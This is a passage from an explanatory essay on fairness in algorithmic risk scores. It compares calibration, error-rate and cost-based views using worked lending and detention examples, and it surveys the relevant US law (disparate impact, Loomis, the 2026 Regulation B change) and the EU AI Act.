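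The drawback is that nobody can read the revised error rates off a table, because records contain arrests and defaults, not a person's true risk at the time of the decision. If 20% and 60% are the true risks in the two-score example, a court that detains people at 60% makes no errors in Grant's sense, despite false positive rates of 43% and 11%. If the 60% group is a mixture of safe people and dangerous ones, the court makes many errors. Nobody can tell from ProPublica's figures which is the case. An auditor would have to find out how good the evidence is for each group, which is hard, but better data could help.

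### Averages, matched people and society at large

Eva's base rate tracking requires average scores to differ between groups by as much as the base rates do. It rests on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The coin program satisfies it, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the intuition. Airports scan everyone's bags although passengers are not equally likely to carry something forbidden, and many people see that as the essence of fairness. Base rate tracking also constrains only group averages, so a tool could satisfy it while giving the safest people in each group the highest scores.

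Fabian Beigang argues that whether a prediction is fair and whether the resulting allocation of loans or detentions is fair are separate questions. To reconcile predictive parity with equalized odds, he proposes comparing matched people, who are alike in everything except the characteristic at issue. Suppose the scores in the two-score example summarise everything relevant about a person. Matching the 200 high scorers in group B with 200 from group A, and the 400 low scorers in group A with 400 from group B, leaves 600 people on each side:

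| | All 1,000, A and B | Matched 600, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 44% and 28% | 33% and 33% |
| Precision | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% and 11% | 20% and 20% |
| False negative rate | 18% and 57% | 40% and 40% |

The conflict disappears because matching has equalised the base rates. Matching has also removed 400 high scorers from group A, including 160 harmless people whom the tool flagged. It can show that the tool treats similar people alike, but it does not address the original complaint that the tool flagged more harmless people in group A.

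The result also depends on what counts as similar. The bank that scored applicants only by zip code refused 62.5% of the Black applicants whose income and credit history implied a 5% risk, and 16% of the white ones. Matching applicants on income and credit history reveals this disparity, but also matching them on zip code would hide it. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to match applicants of different races at all. If lower income is part of what it means to be Black in America, comparing applicants with equal incomes removes part of the difference the comparison was meant to examine.

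Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma comes from looking at one decision in isolation. He contrasts formal equality, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which aims to end social hierarchies. A college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality but perpetuates the inequality between the schools its applicants attended. Green recommends reducing both the disparities that lead up to a decision and the harm to people who are judged unfavorably.

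Bringing base rates closer together and reducing the harm a flag causes would both ease the conflict. Closer base rates would allow smaller gaps between groups. If a flag meant a tenth as many days in jail, the racial gap in jail time among people who would not reoffend would also be a tenth as large. Calling this an "escape" overstates it, because Chouldechova's identity would still apply to every set of flags. Changes such as better schools would also come too late for a judge who has to decide a case today. Green and Hedden disagree about much else, but both think the most useful change may lie outside the algorithm.

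### Counting the costs

The remaining position is to drop parity tests altogether. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as well as possible and set the threshold according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. People with the same risk then get the same decision, even if error rates differ between groups. By this standard, the zip-code bank is at fault because its predictions are needlessly bad, even though they pass a calibration test.

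The threshold then depends on the harms, and jail does more harm to some people than to others. If a typical detention does half as much harm as the crime it might prevent, detaining someone who would lose a home and custody of a child might do three-quarters as much. That would raise the risk threshold for detaining this defendant from 50% to 75%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long accepts different thresholds for different groups if mistakes harm one group more. Where possible, a court would do better to ask about the individual's home and children, because the average harm to a group will be wrong for many of its members.

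The choice of cut-off also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's interests. They define bias as a departure from maximum profit, so a lender that maximises profit can't be biased. In the earlier lending example, a loan to an applicant with a 30% risk of default would, on average, cost the lender money but help the borrower, so the two would choose different cut-offs. Both cut-offs treat equal risks equally, but only the borrower's would give this applicant a loan. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, within groups as well as between them.

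In courts, too, Hellman notes that one can compare only the people a tool scores or include everyone the scores affect, such as future victims. She cites the legal scholar Huq, who asks whether a policy harms a minority group more than it benefits that group. A county that counted only crimes prevented and jail beds used would set a different threshold from one that also counted lost jobs and children left without a parent.

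Weighing the harms of each kind of error is the most complete of these positions, because it produces a decision. It is also the easiest to abuse, since whoever sets the weights can get almost any threshold and call it neutral. Outsiders can use a gap in error rates to spot a harm that the agency left out, which is a good reason to keep publishing error rates even where nobody tries to equalise them.

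### Detention, refusal and help

Suppose a court detains everyone who scores 60% in the two-score example. A harmless man in group A complains that harmless people in his group are almost four times as likely to be detained as those in group B. Hedden and Long could answer that everyone with his risk gets the same treatment. Hellman would first ask where the 60% came from. On the cost view, the man should go free if detaining him does more than 60% as much harm as the crime it might prevent.

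Equalising the error rates would help him, but it would give other people a complaint that is harder to answer. With a fixed number of jail places, the court would have to detain low-risk people from group B in place of high-risk people from group A, and could tell those it detained only that their detention improves a statistic. If the court released the high-risk people without detaining anyone in their place, any further crimes they committed would harm their victims.

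The lender in the earlier example could equalise its false positive rates by lending more to group B. It would lose money, but the new borrowers would benefit on average if the assumptions about credit scores hold. Applicants in group A with the same risk could fairly object to being refused, but the single cut-off would have refused them too. Equal false positive rates are therefore easier to defend in lending than in detention, provided that the lender does not achieve them by refusing safe applicants from group A instead.

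*Fair equality of chances* offers a principle that helps to explain such differences. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit, regardless of their group. If only a person's actual conduct can justify unequal treatment, the principle requires equal error rates. If the decision itself justifies it, and the benefit depends on the outcome, the principle requires equal predictive values. Approved borrowers, for example, gain by repaying and lose by defaulting, so equal default rates across groups give them equal prospects. The principle doesn't determine what justifies unequal treatment, which is what the parties to the COMPAS dispute disagreed about.

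A flag can also bring help. Long imagines a county that gives cash to people with high COMPAS scores. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so a Black defendant with a score of 5 might get nothing while a white defendant with the same score got the money. This example is a strong objection to equal false positive rates as a universal rule. A defender of error-rate balance could reply that only harmful errors matter, and that when a flag brings help, the harmful error is missing someone who needs it. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, so white defendants would then be the ones with a complaint. The county could respond by lowering the threshold for white defendants, which would cost money but take nothing from anyone else. Black defendants with the same scores would still have reason to object to being left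 out.

Calibration matters whether a score is used to assign help or punishment, because a score that overstates one group's risk misdirects either one. Error rates need more interpretation. Where a high rating can bring both closer supervision and help, as in Wisconsin, the error rates alone don't show which group has the stronger complaint.

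## What the law requires and forbids

None of the main American or European laws on risk scores requires equal precision, equal error rates or calibration. The closest thing to a numerical test is a comparison of selection rates in guidelines for employers. The law does forbid some ways of satisfying a fairness measure, so courts and lenders can't simply adopt whichever measure they find most persuasive.

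### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended that.

The ban on disparate treatment concerns the reasons for a decision, so no statistic captures it exactly. The closest statistical rule is a single threshold for everyone. Separate thresholds by race obviously violate the ban, since two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. The 1991 law that ended the ranking of job applicants within ethnic groups also barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races. The ban on disparate treatment can also make calibration harder, as it does for the loan model that Coots and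 colleagues calibrated by adding race and gender.

A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. The person suing shows that a policy affects one group disproportionately. The defendant can answer that the policy meets a legitimate need. The person suing can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the need about as well with less disparity.

The first step typically compares selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. This is only a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap can count if it is statistically significant. Applied to the lending example with groups A and B, it gives these results:

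| Rule | Approved, A and B | B's approval rate as a share of A's | Good payers refused, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 20% | 700 and 400 | 57% | 25% and 54% |
| Just enough extra loans to B to pass | 700 and 560 | 80% | 25% and 39% |
| Fewer loans to A, for equal false positive rates | 431 and 400 | 93% | 54% and 54% |

The four-fifths rule does not use the last column. The lender can pass while refusing good payers far more often in group B than in group A. It can also pass by turning away safe applicants in group A, without helping anyone. If it used applicants' race to do either, it would also be engaging in disparate treatment.

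Accuracy matters in the later steps. If the bank that scored applicants only by zip code switched to income and credit history, the approval rate for Black applicants would rise from 33% of the white rate to 75%. That is still below four-fifths, but the bank could defend the new policy as a sound way to predict default. Because the new policy would be both more accurate and less unequal, the bank could hardly justify keeping the old one.

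An organisation that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because too few minority candidates had done well. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates had passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results for this reason was illegal, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court allowed employers to consider race when designing a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a lender faces less legal risk if it compares several models before using one, and then applies the same formula to everybody.

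### The 2026 change to credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers consumer and business credit. From 1977, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in the Federal Register on 22 April and in force since 21 July, which states that the Act does not provide for it. Neutral criteria remain illegal if they serve as proxies for race or another protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them with that intention. The zip-code bank would therefore still be breaking the law if someone could prove that it ignored income with that intention, but on the Bureau's reading, a bank that ignored income through carelessness would not.

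The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws with phrases that refer to results, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such phrase in the Act, and objects that the 1977 regulation relied only on congressional committee reports. It also thinks disparate-impact liability discourages lenders from trying new methods and pushes them to balance outcomes by race, which may be unconstitutional.

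Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) presents the critics' case. The Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and a 1976 Senate report on the credit law cited *Griggs* as a model. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The critics also argue that the effects test matters more as lenders automate their decisions, because a model can reproduce past discrimination without anyone intending it.

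The strongest precedent against the Bureau is *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The ruling extended to a section on home loans that doesn't mention results and closely resembles the credit law. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling, and that the section's exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if Congress expected disparate-impact claims. But the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after the original section. The critics' case also has a weakness, because the appeals courts that accepted such claims under the credit law barely analyzed its text. A court could reasonably decide either way.

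The rule also removes a legal way to apply different standards to different groups. Regulation B used to let for-profit lenders run special programmes for people who probably wouldn't qualify under their usual standards, and lenders could restrict a programme to members of one race. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

### The lawsuits and the remaining protections

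Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that test lenders' models for discrimination filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

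The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit challenges the same three changes: the end of the effects test, the limits on special programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Neither court has ruled, so lenders must follow the new version for now.

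Judges do not have to accept the Bureau's interpretation of the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumer lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, points out that a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act and ask the court to reject that interpretation. For mortgages and home-equity loans, borrowers can sue under the Fair Housing Act instead. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

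Credit cards, car loans and personal loans mostly fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so protection for these borrowers depends more on state law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed rule that covers home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association says the rule lets people rely on national or census figures instead of a lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the association is right, New Jersey has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and even a small difference in approval rates could lead to a case.

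The association argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. That is a real danger if a lender adjusts its cut-offs until approval rates match across races. The objection is weaker if the lender replaces zip codes with income and credit history, because it would then judge applicants of every race by the same, better information.

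### Risk scores in American courts

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could consider COMPAS at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, and he received six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it improperly used his sex.

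The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the score may not be the deciding factor. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.

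That warning gives judges little guidance because the court did not choose between false positive rates and calibration. A judge worried about the false positive rates ProPublica reported might discount a Black defendant's score, while one who looked at Flores and colleagues' calibration test would see no reason to.

The court came closer to endorsing a fairness measure when it discussed sex. Men and women reoffend at different rates, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both, which is an argument for calibration. But Loomis had claimed a violation of due process, the right to fair legal procedures, and not of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that governments will not discriminate. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a state may use sex in this way.

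Equal protection doctrine makes accuracy a weaker defence. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma justified a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer by showing that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. The US Supreme Court accepted that the difference existed but found it too weak to justify the law. The test for using race is even stricter, and requires the government to show that the use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Separate detention thresholds for Black and white defendants would almost certainly fail that test. Adding race to PATTERN to correct its calibration would probably fail too, even if it made the scores more accurate.

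Unequal results on their own are usually constitutional. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a police recruitment test that Black applicants failed far more often than white ones, because nobody had shown that the government intended to discriminate. A defendant who relied only on COMPAS's false positive rates would also lack proof of intent. American constitutional law therefore permits the gap that ProPublica found but forbids the most direct way of closing it. Remedies that ignore race, such as a higher threshold for everyone, remain legal. It is less clear whether a county could use race to choose among formulas and then apply the same one to every defendant.

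### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some predictions of crime and regulates others. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The preamble gives nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples of facts that are not enough to justify a prediction. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to the crime.

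Under the EU AI Act, tools that police and similar authorities use to predict reoffending are "high-risk" if they don't rely solely on profiling. The Act permits high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. A tool like COMPAS, which also draws on a person's criminal record, would probably be high-risk, though much would depend on how an agency used it. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, unless a lender uses it to detect fraud.

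The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Developers will have to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and document how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used on.

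The Act requires developers to record the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory effects, but lets them choose the metrics. One lender could report equal precision and another equal false positive rates. Hinsch worries that companies will pick the measure that suits them, and the Act doesn't prevent this, although regulators could see which measure a company had picked.

Europe's older discrimination laws apply alongside the Act. They distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, and they set no general numerical limit. They can forbid a prediction even when it is accurate. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices when reliable statistics supported the difference. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal ruled against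 a credit company whose scoring system used sex, native language, age and place of residence. The system had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company had based his score on how people like him repaid their debts, and the tribunal held that it should have assessed his own finances.
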